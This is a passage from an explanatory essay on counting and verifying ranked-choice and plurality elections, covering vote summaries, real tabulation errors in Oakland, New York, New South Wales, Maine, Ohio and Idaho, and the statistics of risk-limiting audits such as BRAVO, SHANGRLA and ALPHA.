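These shortened totals save storage but would make poor evidence, because a reader could not tell from A's 5 and B's 0 how many people voted for either. Xia and Conitzer suggest that discarding details of votes could protect privacy, but they add in a footnote that doing so may make the winner harder to verify later and so requires a lot of trust in the system.

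### Elections with several winners

In *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate for Multi-Winner Voting Rules* (2024), Karia and Lang extend the method to elections that fill several seats. If each candidate has a separate score and the highest scores win, the summary stays short. This covers the single non-transferable vote, in which each voter supports one candidate, and the multi-seat form of Borda. Under approval voting, the summary needs only the differences between scores. In their example with five ballots, B and C each have one more approval than A, who has one more than D. From these ballots, officials need only those differences to find the two winners after more ballots arrive.

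Rules that judge whole groups of candidates can need much larger summaries. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, each voter gives a group the Borda score of their favourite member, and the group with the highest total wins. Two piles of ballots are equivalent only if every possible group has the same total in both. There are 120 possible groups with ten candidates and three seats, and 184,756 with 20 candidates and ten seats. The totals of overlapping groups constrain each other, so it may be possible to encode them in far fewer bits than listing each one separately would take. Karia and Lang's upper and lower bounds on the number of bits needed are far apart.

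Karia and Lang did not find the minimal summary for the single transferable vote (STV), the multi-seat form of IRV, and they describe the problem as quite challenging. STV reduces a ballot's weight after it has helped to elect someone, and the size of the reduction can depend on totals from the whole contest. A table of how many voters rank x above all of A does not record which of those voters have already used part of their vote. Karia and Lang also leave the question open for the Phragmén rule and the Method of Equal Shares, which use approval ballots.

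### Approximate summaries of a stream of votes

Officials can use shorter summaries if they accept an approximate answer. In *Fishing out Winners from Vote Streams* (2015), Bhattacharyya and Dey consider a website that receives votes continuously and must be able to report the winner at any moment. Online participation systems can have as many candidates as voters, so even storing one total per candidate may take too much memory. They prove that finding the exact winner requires storing essentially all the votes, because the lead may be so small that any vote could change the result.

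They therefore look for an ε-winner, a candidate who could win if at most a fraction ε of the votes changed. If changing the result would take more votes than that, the true winner is the only ε-winner. Their programs estimate the totals from a random sample of the votes, with a small chance δ of giving a wrong answer. Under plurality, the sample size needed depends on ε and δ but not on the number of votes cast.

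A counting method by Misra and Gries estimates the totals with a fixed number of counters, k. A vote for a candidate who already has a counter adds one to it, and a vote for any other candidate starts an empty counter. If no counter is empty, the method discards the vote and subtracts one from every counter. This removes k + 1 votes, so it can happen at most s/(k + 1) times among s sampled votes, and no candidate's count can be too low by more than that. With 99 counters, the counting error is at most 1% of the sample, however many candidates there are.

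For Condorcet methods such as Copeland's, the program can estimate the pairwise matrix from sampled ballots. If there are very many candidates, keeping the sampled ballots themselves takes less memory. Bhattacharyya and Dey do not cover IRV. For an ordinary election with ten candidates, exact totals take little memory, so the method has little benefit. The method also uses the votes as the software delivers them, so it cannot detect a misread ballot.

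### Asking voters again

Communication complexity, on which IRV does better than Borda, measures how many bits voters must send when officials can question them in several rounds.

Officials begin by asking every voter for a favourite. After each elimination, they ask only the voters who supported the eliminated candidate to name another. When j candidates remain, the weakest has at most V/j votes, because the lowest total cannot exceed the average. With ten candidates, voters name at most V(1 + 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/3) candidates in all, or about 2.4 each. With n candidates, the number of names per voter grows as log n, and each name takes about log n bits, which gives the (log n)² bits per voter mentioned earlier. Borda takes about n log n bits per voter because it can require voters to send their full rankings.

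Conitzer and Sandholm described this procedure for IRV in 2005, but they could not rule out one that used fewer bits. In May 2026, de Panafieu and colleagues proved that no procedure can reduce the number of bits by more than a constant factor. They constructed a large collection of elections with the same winner. For any two of them, replacing some voters in one election with the corresponding voters from the other can produce a different winner. If voters gave the same answers in both elections, they would also give those answers in the mixed one, so officials would name the original winner, which would be wrong. Each election in the collection therefore needs its own sequence of answers, so the number of bits must be at least the logarithm of the number of elections.

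Plurality with runoff also appears to need far fewer bits on this measure. A summary sent only once must include the whole pairwise matrix, because any two candidates might reach the runoff. With a second round, each voter only has to say which of the two finalists she prefers, so the total is on the order of V log n bits.

IRV needs equally little communication if the candidates fit on a single line from left to right and every voter likes candidates less the further they are from her favourite on either side. After an elimination, a voter needs only one bit to say whether her next choice is to the left or the right. For STV with a fixed number of seats, de Panafieu and colleagues find that communication grows at the same order as for IRV in general. They recommend the round-by-round procedure for online voting platforms, but consider it unrealistic for large political elections because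 voters would have to stay online or return whenever officials had another question.

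## What has gone wrong when ranked ballots were tabulated centrally?

Short precinct totals are not enough to determine an IRV winner, so election offices usually bring a record of every ballot to one place and use software to count the rounds. *Tabulation Options for RCV Tabulation*, part of the manual for the tabulation program RCTab, lists the full set of ballots or cast vote records (CVRs) as a requirement.

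Staff also have to tell the program how to treat irregular ballots, and the rules differ from place to place. If a voter leaves the first column blank and marks a second choice, the ballot counts for the second choice at once in Oakland and New York City, but for nobody in Colorado. Maine accepts one blank column but stops counting a ballot after two in a row. If a voter gives two candidates the same rank, Oakland, New York and Maine stop counting the ballot at that rank, while Minneapolis goes on to the next one. Most places break a tie for last place by drawing lots, and the count can't continue until they do. Some election laws cover only some of these cases.

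*Despite Dunlap’s concession, 2nd District race still headed to ranked choice runoff*, by Budion and Davis, describes how Maine counted a congressional race in November 2026. Towns run the election and have two days to report official totals. State staff verify those totals and, if no candidate has a majority, run the ranked-choice rounds in Augusta, where the public can watch in person or by livestream.

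### A setting for skipped rankings in Oakland

In November 2022, Alameda County, California, certified the wrong winner for the District 4 seat on Oakland's school board. Staff had turned on a setting that set aside any ballot with a blank first column until the second round, although Oakland's charter requires such a ballot to count for the next choice immediately. According to the Alameda County Registrar of Voters' *Ranked-Choice Voting Tally*, the setting suspended 235 ballots in the contest. McCune and Wilson's Oakland example comes from the same contest.

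FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, discovered the error by rerunning the count from the CVRs, and Election Law Blog published its account. In the official first round, Mike Hutchinson was 29 votes behind Pecolia Manigo, so the software eliminated him. Manigo then lost narrowly to Nick Resnick. The suspended ballots included 80 votes for Hutchinson and 14 for Manigo. With those votes in the first round, Hutchinson would have led Manigo by 37, and she would have been eliminated instead. Enough of her supporters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick that Hutchinson would have won.

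Oakland's charter already required the county to release cast vote records during the count, but the county released them only after certification, as Alameda Post's *County Supervisors Tighten Election Procedures* reports. The registrar confirmed the mistake less than a week after FairVote and an allied group reported it. By then it was unclear whether he had the power to change a certified result. Resnick took office on 9 January 2023 and resigned on 21 February, and a judge declared Hutchinson the winner on 6 March, according to Ballotpedia's *Oakland Unified School District, California, elections (2022)*.

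The county's routine hand tally had not revealed the problem. Alameda County's *Report of 1% Manual Tally* lists 43 randomly chosen batches of ballots, and the hand count matched the machine total in every one. Such a tally can detect a scanner that miscounts a batch, but it does not test whether the software handles skipped rankings as the charter requires or eliminates the right candidate.

Precinct totals from the same software would not have exposed the fault either, because they would have left out the same 235 ballots. If people in each precinct had instead tallied the nine totals a three-candidate contest needs, following the charter, the sums would have shown Hutchinson ahead of Manigo.

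The immediate cause was a clerical mistake, but it could not have happened with plurality ballots, which have no rankings to skip. The voting rule also made the mistake matter. The missing ballots changed the gap between Hutchinson and Manigo by only 66 votes, but that changed who faced Resnick in the last round, and he lost the seat as a result.

In October 2024 the county's supervisors ordered the registrar to release CVRs before certification. According to Local News Matters' *Alameda County elections chief Tim Dupuis to retire* (2026), critics then complained that he first released the November 2024 records as PDF files, which outsiders could not easily use to verify the tallies.

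### Test ballots in New York's mayoral primary

Before an election, New York City election staff run marked test ballots through every scanner and then clear the results from the central system. In June 2021, staff in one borough did not clear them, according to the New York City Board of Elections' *Meeting of the Commissioners of Elections in the City of New York* (2021). City Limits identified the borough as Queens and put the number of test ballots at 135,000. On 29 June the board included the test ballots in its first ranked count of the Democratic mayoral primary and reported 941,832 ballots. The correct figure was 799,827, according to the Ridgewood Times (2021).

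Eric Adams, the leading candidate, questioned the numbers, and observers on social media noticed that the first round had 142,005 more votes than the board had reported on election night. THE CITY's *BOE Promises Do-Over After Pulling Preliminary Mayoral Results Over Vote ‘Discrepancy’* reports that the board withdrew the results five hours after publishing them. The board cleared the affected system, loaded the real results again and released new rounds the next day. A week later, Adams led Kathryn Garcia by roughly 8,400 votes, according to THE CITY's *Eric Adams declares victory over Garcia in NYC mayoral primary* (2021), so the number of test ballots had been about sixteen times his margin.

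In this case, simple totals did expose the error, because the election-night count of first choices showed how many ballots there should have been. Rerunning the tabulation from the cast vote records (CVRs) would have reproduced the error, because those records included the test ballots.

The cause was an ordinary administrative error. Staff have to clear test data under any voting rule, and the New York City Public Advocate blamed the board, not ranked voting, in *Public Advocate's Statement On The NYC Board Of Elections Reporting Issues* (2021). But the new rule added some pressure. Officials told the commissioners they had been trying to release ranked results quickly, and that in a regular election they would have caught the mistake during the roughly three weeks of review before certification.

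### Software that misapplied the law in New South Wales

New South Wales elects its councils by single transferable vote (STV), in which a candidate's votes above the quota for election pass to other candidates. The software picks these surplus votes at random from the votes in the last transfer the candidate received.

In the 2012 Griffith election, Paul Rossetto received 83 votes from the surpluses of candidates already elected, then 99 from an eliminated candidate, which took him past the quota. The software used all 182 votes in the next transfer, but *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (Conway, Blom and colleagues, 2016) concludes that only the 99 should have been available. Most of the transferred votes went to Alison Balind, which helped her overtake Rina Mercuri for a seat.

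Because the count involves chance, Conway and colleagues ran their own version a million times. Mercuri won in about 91% of the runs, but they believe the software error cut her chance of winning to about 10%. They warn that the legislation is vague and that their own program may have faults. However, the state's 2008 software handled a similar case in Gwydir the way they recommend, and the electoral commission corrected its program when the researchers reported the error.

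An expert in vote counting had certified that the specification matched the law, and a testing company had certified that the software matched the specification. Neither noticed that two parts of the specification contradicted each other. Conway and colleagues found the contradiction only after days of trying to reconcile their results with the official ones.

They found two more errors in the 2016 elections. In three instances, the software resolved a three-way tie for last place by removing the wrong candidate, and in another it rounded the wrong candidate's votes down. They think neither error changed who won, but they could not confirm this without the source code. The neighbouring Australian Capital Territory does publish its code. Days before officials were due to use the program in a live count, researchers there found a bug that made the count work or fail depending on whether the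 number of candidates was odd or even.

The Griffith error arose several rounds into the count, so first-choice totals from polling places could not have exposed it. The published ballots and the official figures for each round did, but only years later. The error occurred largely because the law on surpluses is hard to turn into a program. Single-winner IRV has no surpluses, but it can have three-way ties for last place.

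The random transfers also limit what anyone can prove by rerunning the count. In Mosman, Anne Connon had a 96.8% chance of winning but lost, and nobody outside the commission can tell whether she was unlucky or the random choices were unfair. Conway and colleagues propose that officials first publish the votes and then pick a starting number for the random choices in public, for example by throwing dice. With that number and the source code, anyone could repeat the count exactly.

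### Ballots left out of the count

In Maine's July 2020 primary, officials omitted about 11,000 ballots from four ranked counts. Staff had chosen the wrong computer file when uploading ballot images, and one memory device had failed. The assistant director of elections noticed the error while proofreading the results, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Primary results are unchanged after count of 11,000 ballots* (2020). The secretary of state then reran the rounds on a livestream. About a fifth of the ballots in the Republican primary for the 2nd Congressional District had been missing, but the winner's final share fell only from 59% to 58%, and no outcome changed. Comparing each town's total with the number of ballots in the central file would have shown that ballots were missing.

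According to Blaze Media's *Maine ranked-choice count marred by flash drive error* (2026), officials in Biddeford, Maine, said that in June 2026 the city sent the state a flash drive with local results instead of the one for the ranked contests. State investigators later collected the right drive.

Plurality counts have lost ballots in much the same way. In November 2026, Lucas County, Ohio, certified results that gave Republican Ed Schimmel a 40-vote lead in a state House race. Staff had rebuilt the election database two days into early voting and forgotten to load the results of 2,567 ballots already cast. They found the error while preparing for a recount, and adding the missing votes put Democrat David Fournier ahead by 312, according to WVXU's *Democrats may have picked up another Ohio House seat* (2026). The board certified the corrected result on 4 December, as HeadTopics' *Lucas County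 Board Certifies Ohio House District 44 Results* reports.

Summability gave no protection here, because the missing votes were not in any total the county had included. Adding the published numbers, or rerunning CVRs exported from the rebuilt database, would have produced the same wrong winner. Officials could have found the gap by comparing the number of ballots with the number of early voters. Correcting the count was simpler than in Maine because officials only had to add the missing votes.

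In Latah County, Idaho, machines counted 2,342 early ballots that same month, but the results never reached the state's reporting system. Those ballots made up 12.9% of the county's total, according to IBTimes UK's *Idaho Election Bombshell After 2,675 Ballots Go Missing Across Two Counties*. County staff noticed the omission during their review before certification, and a full recount changed no winner. Anyone with the machines' own totals could have found this error by adding them up.

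| Election | Rule | Who found the fault | Time from election day to disclosure | Wrong winner certified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oakland, 2022 | IRV | Campaigners for IRV | 50 days | Yes |
| New York City, 2021 | IRV | A candidate and observers | 7 days | No |
| Griffith, 2012 | STV | University researchers | Years | Probably |
| Maine, 2020 | IRV | State staff | 20 days | No |
| Lucas County, 2026 | Plurality | County staff | 28 days | Yes |
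| Latah County, 2026 | Plurality | County staff | About a week | No |

These cases are too few, and depend too much on what reporters and researchers happened to notice, to show which rule produces more errors. But they suggest that the two kinds of fault need different checks. Staff found the missing ballots by checking records they already had. The errors in Oakland and Griffith, where software ran the rounds wrongly, were found only because outsiders had the ballots and wrote or ran their own program.

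### The dispute over central counting

Critics say that IRV takes too long and that voters cannot follow it. In Blaze Media's *Ranked-choice voting’s losing streak gets longer* (2026), Harry Roth calls it "harder to understand and easier to distrust" and lists Indiana and Ohio as states that banned it in 2026. There was a delay in Washington, D.C., which first used IRV in a June 2026 primary. People voted on a Tuesday, and the elections board planned to run the first ranked count the following Sunday, according to WTOP's *Chair of DC elections gives update on tabulating ranked choice votes* (2026). But staff also had to process more than 20,000 late-arriving mail ballots, which would have delayed a close plurality result too.

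Parry and Kidd (2024), in *Addressing Concerns About Instant Runoff Voting*, object that critics often ask such questions only about IRV, which makes plurality look better than it is. The miscount in Lucas County supports their objection. They also conclude that voters' ballot errors under IRV are generally rare and unlikely to change an outcome. Oakland is only a partial exception, because the irregular ballots there would have done no harm if the software had handled them correctly.

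Defenders of IRV point out that Maine, Ireland and Australia count ranked ballots routinely, and that anyone can rerun a count from published CVRs. Reporters did this in Alaska in November 2026, before the official ranked count. In the US House race, Republican Nick Begich led the independent Bill Hill by about six points, and Democrat Eric Hafner had nearly 8%. Hafner's votes could have put Hill ahead, but more than 45% of his voters ranked nobody else, so Begich won the rerun by about three points. First-choice totals could not have shown this. However, the file was incomplete and the reporters had to imitate the settings of official software they could not use, according to Alaska Public Media's *Where does ranked choice voting leave Peltola and other candidates* (2026).

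I find the defenders' argument convincing only where officials publish the records in time.

San Francisco posts cast vote records (CVRs) throughout its count, but Alameda's came out too late to stop the wrong candidate from taking office. Publishing CVRs also reduces privacy, because an unusual ranking can identify the voter who cast it.

Australia's Senate elections, which use STV, have a further safeguard. Polling-place staff count first preferences by hand in front of party observers, so software has little opportunity to alter them unnoticed. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) reports a search for the smallest number of changed votes that would have altered each 2022 result. In the Australian Capital Territory, the search found a way to change the outcome by altering 14,137 ballots, but it found no way to do so without changing first preferences. Precinct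 totals can therefore protect part of a ranked count even when the winner cannot be calculated from them.

A rerun also cannot detect a misread ballot. The League of Women Voters of Oakland asked for a full hand recount of the District 4 contest to find out whether the paper ballots matched the machine tally. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) describes an Australian check in which officials compared the first six preferences on 1,510 Senate ballot papers with the electronic records and found four errors. From several such estimates, the paper puts the error rate between 0.01% and 0.38% of the digits voters write. Conway and colleagues worry more about the software that creates the file of votes than about the software that counts it, because a fault in the file-creating software could change a result without outsiders being able to notice. They want observers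 to be able to check the paper ballots against the published file.

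## How can a random sample of ballots confirm a winner?

A full hand count of trustworthy paper ballots would show who won, whatever went wrong in the software, but it takes a lot of work. A risk-limiting audit (RLA) starts with a random sample and moves to a full hand count only if the sample leaves too much doubt. Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, introduced the method in 2008 and named it a year later.

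The audit starts from the hypothesis that the reported outcome is wrong. Auditors draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and the result replaces the reported outcome if the two differ. The risk limit is the largest chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected, whether a bug, a clerical mistake or fraud caused it.

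### What the risk limit means

In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) warn that people sometimes mistake the risk limit for the chance that the final outcome is wrong. Suppose officials audit 1,000 contests at a risk limit of 5%, and 10 of the reported outcomes are wrong. On average, the audits miss at most 5% of those 10, or half a contest. They leave the 990 correct outcomes unchanged, because an audit changes an outcome only after a full hand count. On average, at most about 1 final outcome in 2,000 is wrong, not 1 in 20. If all the reported outcomes had been right, all the final ones would be right too.

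The definition of a risk-limiting audit doesn't require auditors to take a sample. An official could roll a twenty-sided die and order a full hand count unless it landed on 20. A wrong outcome would then go uncorrected 1 time in 20, which satisfies a 5% risk limit, but 95% of correct outcomes would also lead to a full count. The difficult part is designing an audit that usually stops early when the reported winner actually won.

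### The BRAVO test

*BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) proposed the ballot-polling audit that *PROVIDENCE* (2022) describes as the most popular. In ballot polling, auditors read the sampled ballots without looking at how the machine interpreted them. BRAVO uses a test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945.

Suppose officials report that A beat B with a share s of the votes. BRAVO compares this claim with an exact tie, the wrong outcome hardest to tell apart from a win for A. A random ballot shows a vote for A with probability s if the report is right and 1/2 if the race was tied. A ballot for A is therefore s ÷ 1/2 = 2s times as likely under the report as under a tie, and a ballot for B is 2(1 − s) times as likely.

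Auditors start with a figure of 1. Each time they draw a ballot, they multiply the figure by 2s if the vote is for A or by 2(1 − s) if it is for B, then return the ballot to the pile. They stop when the figure reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, or 20 for a 5% limit.

If A reportedly won by 55% to 45%, the multipliers are 1.1 and 0.9. The first ten draws might go as follows.

| Draw | Ballot | Multiply by | Running figure |
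| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 1.1 | 1.100 |
| 2 | B | 0.9 | 0.990 |
| 3 | A | 1.1 | 1.089 |
| 4 | A | 1.1 | 1.198 |
| 5 | B | 0.9 | 1.078 |
| 6 | A | 1.1 | 1.186 |
| 7 | B | 0.9 | 1.067 |
| 8 | A | 1.1 | 1.174 |
| 9 | A | 1.1 | 1.291 |
| 10 | B | 0.9 | 1.162 |

Ten ballots are very weak evidence. Even if every ballot drawn were for A, it would take 32 draws for the figure to pass 20.

Logarithms give the audit's expected length because they turn the multiplication into addition. Each ballot for A adds ln 1.1 = 0.09531, and each ballot for B subtracts 0.10536. If A's true share is 55%, the average gain per ballot is 0.55 × 0.09531 − 0.45 × 0.10536, or about 0.00501. Dividing the target, ln 20 = 2.996, by this average gives 598 ballots. The last ballot can overshoot the target by at most 0.095, so the expected length is between 598 and about 617 ballots. Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, simulated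 1,000 such audits, which took 598 ballots on average. Individual audits vary a lot, and by a standard approximation, about one in ten would need more than 1,200 ballots.

When there are more than two candidates, auditors keep a separate figure for the winner against each loser. For each pair, s is the winner's share of the votes reported for those two, and ballots for anyone else don't change the figure. The audit stops when every figure has reached the threshold.

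### Why auditors can check after every ballot

Stopping the sampling as soon as the results look good usually invalidates a statistical test. If auditors ran a conventional 5% test after every draw and kept drawing until it passed, even an exact tie would eventually pass.

BRAVO avoids this problem. In a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the figure by 1.1 or by 0.9, so on average the figure doesn't change. If A lost, it shrinks on average. A sequence whose expected next value is never above its current value is called a supermartingale. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if a supermartingale starts at 1 and never goes negative, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

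This holds because no stopping rule can raise the average of a supermartingale. Suppose auditors stop when the figure reaches 20, and let p be the probability that this happens when A did not win. Those cases contribute at least 20p to the average final figure, and the other cases contribute zero or more. The average cannot exceed the starting value of 1, so 20p is at most 1 and p is at most 5%.

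The risk of confirming the wrong winner is usually far below the limit. Suppose B won by 55% to 45%, but officials reported the reverse. The cube of the running figure then also shrinks on average, since 0.45 × 1.1³ + 0.55 × 0.9³ = 0.9999, so Ville's inequality applies to it too. The chance that the audit confirms A is therefore at most 1 in 20³, or 1 in 8,000.

In practice, auditors usually fetch many ballots at once. Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, give an example with a reported share of 75%, a 10% risk limit and rounds of 20 ballots. The figure passes the threshold at the 22nd ballot but is below it at the 40th and 60th. Auditors who recorded the order of the draws can stop after the second round, because Ville's inequality applies to the highest value the figure has reached, but those who have only the totals for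 each round must continue until the 80th ballot.

Zagórski and colleagues designed tests that work on rounds of ballots without a record of the order in which the ballots were drawn. For the state margins in the 2016 presidential election, they calculated the first-round size that would give a 90% chance of stopping the audit. Their ATHENA test needed about half as many ballots as BRAVO applied to round totals, and 15% to 29% fewer than BRAVO applied in order of selection. The proof for a related test, MINERVA, assumes that officials fix the size of every round before drawing any ballots. *PROVIDENCE* describes a more flexible method, which Rhode Island's Board of Elections has used.

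### Why the margin matters more than the electorate

The calculation that gave 598 ballots did not use the number of votes cast. If the ballots are well mixed, each draw has a 55% chance of showing a vote for A, whether the pile holds 20,000 ballots or 20 million.

The figure grows faster when the margin is wider. If m is the winner's lead as a fraction of the votes for the two candidates, the figure's logarithm rises by an average of about m²/2 per ballot. The expected sample is therefore about 2 ln(1/risk limit)/m², or 6/m² at a 5% risk limit. Halving the margin quadruples the expected sample, from about 600 ballots for a lead of 10 percentage points to about 2,400 for 5 points. A 1-point lead takes about 60,000.

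Officials reported that Barack Obama won 61.1% of the 13.7 million votes cast for president in California in 2008. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots, about 24 of them from Los Angeles County, could have confirmed his win there at a 10% risk limit. Across 255 state presidential contests between 1992 and 2008, Lindeman and colleagues found a median expected sample of 307 ballots per state. A fixed percentage, such as the 1% of precincts that Californian counties count by hand, doesn't adjust for the margin, so it can be far more than necessary in a landslide and far too little in a close local race.

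Small contests benefit less from sampling. Finding individual ballots in boxes takes time, and Stark estimates that a full hand count becomes cheaper once the sample reaches 5% to 15% of the ballots. He simulated a contest with 20,000 ballots in which auditors switched to a full count after 2,000. If the winner had 55%, good methods required a little over 800 ballots on average. If the winner had 51%, every method he compared required more than 17,000, because the sample seldom confirmed the winner before the switch.

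### One test for many voting rules

BRAVO needs a contest that can be split into pairs of candidates, with each ballot counting for one or the other. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* (Stark, 2020) introduced a more general framework, SHANGRLA, which turns a contest's outcome into a list of assertions about the ballots. If all the assertions are true, the reported winner really won.

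Each assertion has an assorter, a function that assigns a number to every ballot. The assertion is true exactly when the average of these numbers over all ballots exceeds 1/2. For "A beat B" under plurality, a ballot for A scores 1, a ballot for B scores 0, and any other ballot, including a blank one, scores 1/2.

Suppose 1,000 ballots include 400 for A, 350 for B, 150 for C and 100 blanks. The average for A against B is (400 + 250 × 1/2)/1,000 = 0.525, and for A against C it is (400 + 450 × 1/2)/1,000 = 0.625. Both exceed one half, so A won. Doubling the first average and subtracting 1 gives the diluted margin, 5%, which is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots in the population being sampled. It is smaller than A's lead as a share of the votes for A and B because the denominator also includes ballots for neither candidate, which can be drawn in the sample too.

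Other voting rules require only a different way of scoring ballots. Under the Borda count, a ballot's score is A's points minus B's points plus the most points a candidate can get on one ballot, all divided by twice that maximum. With three candidates, a ballot ranked A, B, C scores (2 − 1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, and one ranked B, A, C scores 0.25. In the earlier example with 100 voters, where A had 130 Borda points and B had 120, the average score is 0.525. If a candidate needs two thirds of the valid votes, a ballot for her scores 0.75, a ballot for anyone else scores 0, and an invalid ballot scores 1/2. The average then exceeds one half only if she has more than two thirds of the valid votes.

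For IRV, Stark uses assertions that, if all true, prove the reported winner won, although some can be false even when the reported winner is correct. The framework also covers audits that compare paper ballots with the machine's records, where the scores are based on the machine's errors.

The same sampled ballots can test every assertion at once. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) describes a procedure in which auditors cross off each assertion once the sample confirms it and finish when none is left. They can also stop sampling at any time and count every ballot, because a full count cannot increase the risk.

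An RLA doesn't need stronger evidence for each assertion when it tests many of them. Statisticians usually demand this because each test is another chance for a false positive, but an RLA confirms the reported winner only if it accepts every assertion. If that candidate actually lost, at least one assertion is false, and the audit has at most a 5% chance of accepting it. The chance of accepting every assertion is therefore also at most 5%.

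### Tests that learn from the sample

Wald's test has the smallest expected sample when the reported share is exactly right and the sample size has no cap. But it can fail badly when the right candidate won by less than officials reported. If they report 70% for A, who really received 60%, the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.6. A typical ten ballots, six for A and four for B, multiply to 0.976, so the figure tends to fall even though A won easily. In *ClipAudit* (2017), Rivest concludes that BRAVO would very probably lead to a full count in this case. His own test uses only the winner's lead in the sample, not the reported share. It needs about 20% more ballots when the report is exact.

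Stark's ALPHA test instead updates the share as the audit goes on. Before each draw, it combines the reported share with the ballots seen so far, as if the report were the result of d earlier draws. With d = 100, a reported share of 70% and 60 votes for A among the first 100 ballots, the new estimate is (70 + 60)/200 = 65%, so the next multipliers are 1.3 and 0.7. The auditors set these multipliers before seeing the next ballot, and the multipliers still average 1 in a tie, so Ville's inequality still holds. ALPHA keeps the estimate above one half. It also works with the fractional scores that many SHANGRLA assorters give.

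Stark's simulations at a 5% risk limit compare the average number of ballots for the two tests.

| A's true share | Reported share | BRAVO | ALPHA, d = 10 | ALPHA, d = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 55% | 598 | 822 | 608 |
| 55% | 60% | over 10 million in some runs | 826 | 898 |
| 60% | 60% | 149 | 187 | 151 |
| 60% | 70% | over 10 million in some runs | 195 | 326 |
| 70% | 50.5% | 757 | 54 | 189 |

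A small d helps most when the report is far off, but it makes the audit longer when the report is exact. Stark describes savings of up to five orders of magnitude, but these come from simulations that allowed up to 10 million draws. A real audit would switch to a full hand count long before that.

Statisticians also describe these tests as a gambler's bets. The gambler starts with one dollar and bets at even odds that the next ballot is for A. BRAVO corresponds to staking a fixed share of her money, equal to the reported margin. With a 10-point margin, she gains or loses 10% of her money on each bet. In a tied contest the game is fair, so she has at most a 5% chance of ever turning one dollar into 20. If officials overstate the margin slightly, her money grows more slowly. If they report about twice the true margin or more, she stakes so much that she tends to lose her money even though the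 odds favour her.

Improving the betting strategy therefore improves the audit. In *RiLACS* (2021), Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas developed several strategies, including SqKelly, which needs no reported share. It spreads its bets over many possible margins and gives more weight to small ones. Stark tested it on 20,000 ballots, this time without returning ballots to the pile or switching early to a full count. When A's reported share was 70% but the true share was 55%, Wald's test needed 14,260 ballots on average, ALPHA with d = 10 needed 874, and SqKelly needed 587. When A's reported and true shares were both 51%, SqKelly needed 14,255 ballots on average and Wald's test needed 7,702. No strategy is best for every contest, but a poor choice only means examining more ballots, since all of them keep to the risk limit. According to *Doing More With Less* (2025), the SHANGRLA software was using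 the ALPHA test by then.

### Dice, seeds and commitments

The guarantee depends on a fair draw, in which every ballot has the same chance of selection and nobody can predict the sample. Observers must also be able to check this. Lindeman and Stark therefore reject letting officials pick the sample themselves, drawing slips of paper from a container, and using random numbers from Excel.

One recommended way to choose the ballots is to roll dice in public. The digits form a seed for a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns the seed into a long list of numbers that behave as if they were random. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the list. If several people each contribute digits, one honest participant is enough to stop the others from rigging the sample. In a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, the four people present supplied two digits each.

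*SOBA* describes how auditors use each random number to pick a ballot. The generator produces a fraction between 0 and 1. Auditors multiply it by the number of ballots, round up, and look up the result in the ballot manifest. In Lindeman and Stark's example, three batches hold 230, 312 and 280 ballots, so ballot 254 is the 24th in batch 2. Under *SOBA*, auditors treat a missing ballot as a vote for the runner-up in every contest, so that nobody can help the reported winner by hiding ballots.

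In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) propose a way to sample ballots without a manifest. On election night, poll workers in each polling place include each ballot in the sample independently, with the same small probability. If the reported margins in the 2016 presidential election were correct, a 1% sample would have had at least a 99% chance of confirming the winner in 42 states at a 5% risk limit. The method can require reading far more ballots than BRAVO in states with wide margins, but many people can do the work at once, before the ballots leave the polling place.

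Officials must publish the reported results before anyone rolls the dice used to draw the sample. If auditors could choose s after seeing the sample, they could pick the value that made the running figure largest, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply. The manifest must also be final before the roll, or someone could renumber the ballots to steer the draw away from a suspect box.

Audits that compare paper ballots with the machine's records require officials to commit to those records too before the sample is drawn. Suppose a hacker has altered 500 of 10,000 records. A sample of 200 would contain about ten of the altered ones. If she could still edit the file after seeing the list of selected ballots, she would only need to restore those ten, and the audit would find no errors. In Merced, the auditors posted their electronic interpretation of every ballot online beforehand, so that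 anyone could check that it did not change. Stark compares this to checking an expense report, where the employee submits the claims first and the auditor then adds them up and asks for a random selection of the receipts.

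## How do ballot-polling, batch-comparison and ballot-level comparison audits differ?

Suppose 100,000 people vote in a contest between two candidates, and officials report 55,000 votes for A and 45,000 for B, a diluted margin of 10%. At a 5% risk limit, a ballot-polling audit needs about 600 ballots on average if the reported totals are right, as the BRAVO calculation showed. Comparison audits check the paper ballots against the voting system's records. A ballot-level comparison audit may need only 61 ballots, while a batch-comparison audit may need to count 15,000.

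### Comparing single ballots with their records

In a ballot-level comparison audit, officials first commit to CVRs that add up to the reported totals. Auditors then compare each ballot they draw with its CVR. A ballot for B supports the reported outcome if its CVR also shows B, whereas in a ballot-polling audit it would be evidence against A.

An overstatement is an error that made A's lead look larger than it was. If the CVR shows A and the paper shows B, the overstatement is two votes, because correcting the record reduces A's lead by two. If the CVR shows A and the paper is blank, or the CVR is blank and the paper shows B, the overstatement is one vote. An understatement makes the lead look too small, so finding one adds to the evidence that A won.

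If officials sort the paper ballots into a pile for each candidate, the piles can serve as the record in place of an electronic one, as in *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019). A ballot for a loser in the winner's pile is then a two-vote overstatement of the margin between them.

If A did not win, the CVRs overstate A's lead by at least 10,000 votes. One ballot can account for at most two of those votes, so at least 5,000 ballots, or 5%, have an overstatement. A random ballot has at most a 95% chance of showing no overstatement, and 59 in a row have less than a 5% chance. So 59 ballots without an error would be enough, but this argument doesn't show how to continue the audit after finding an error.

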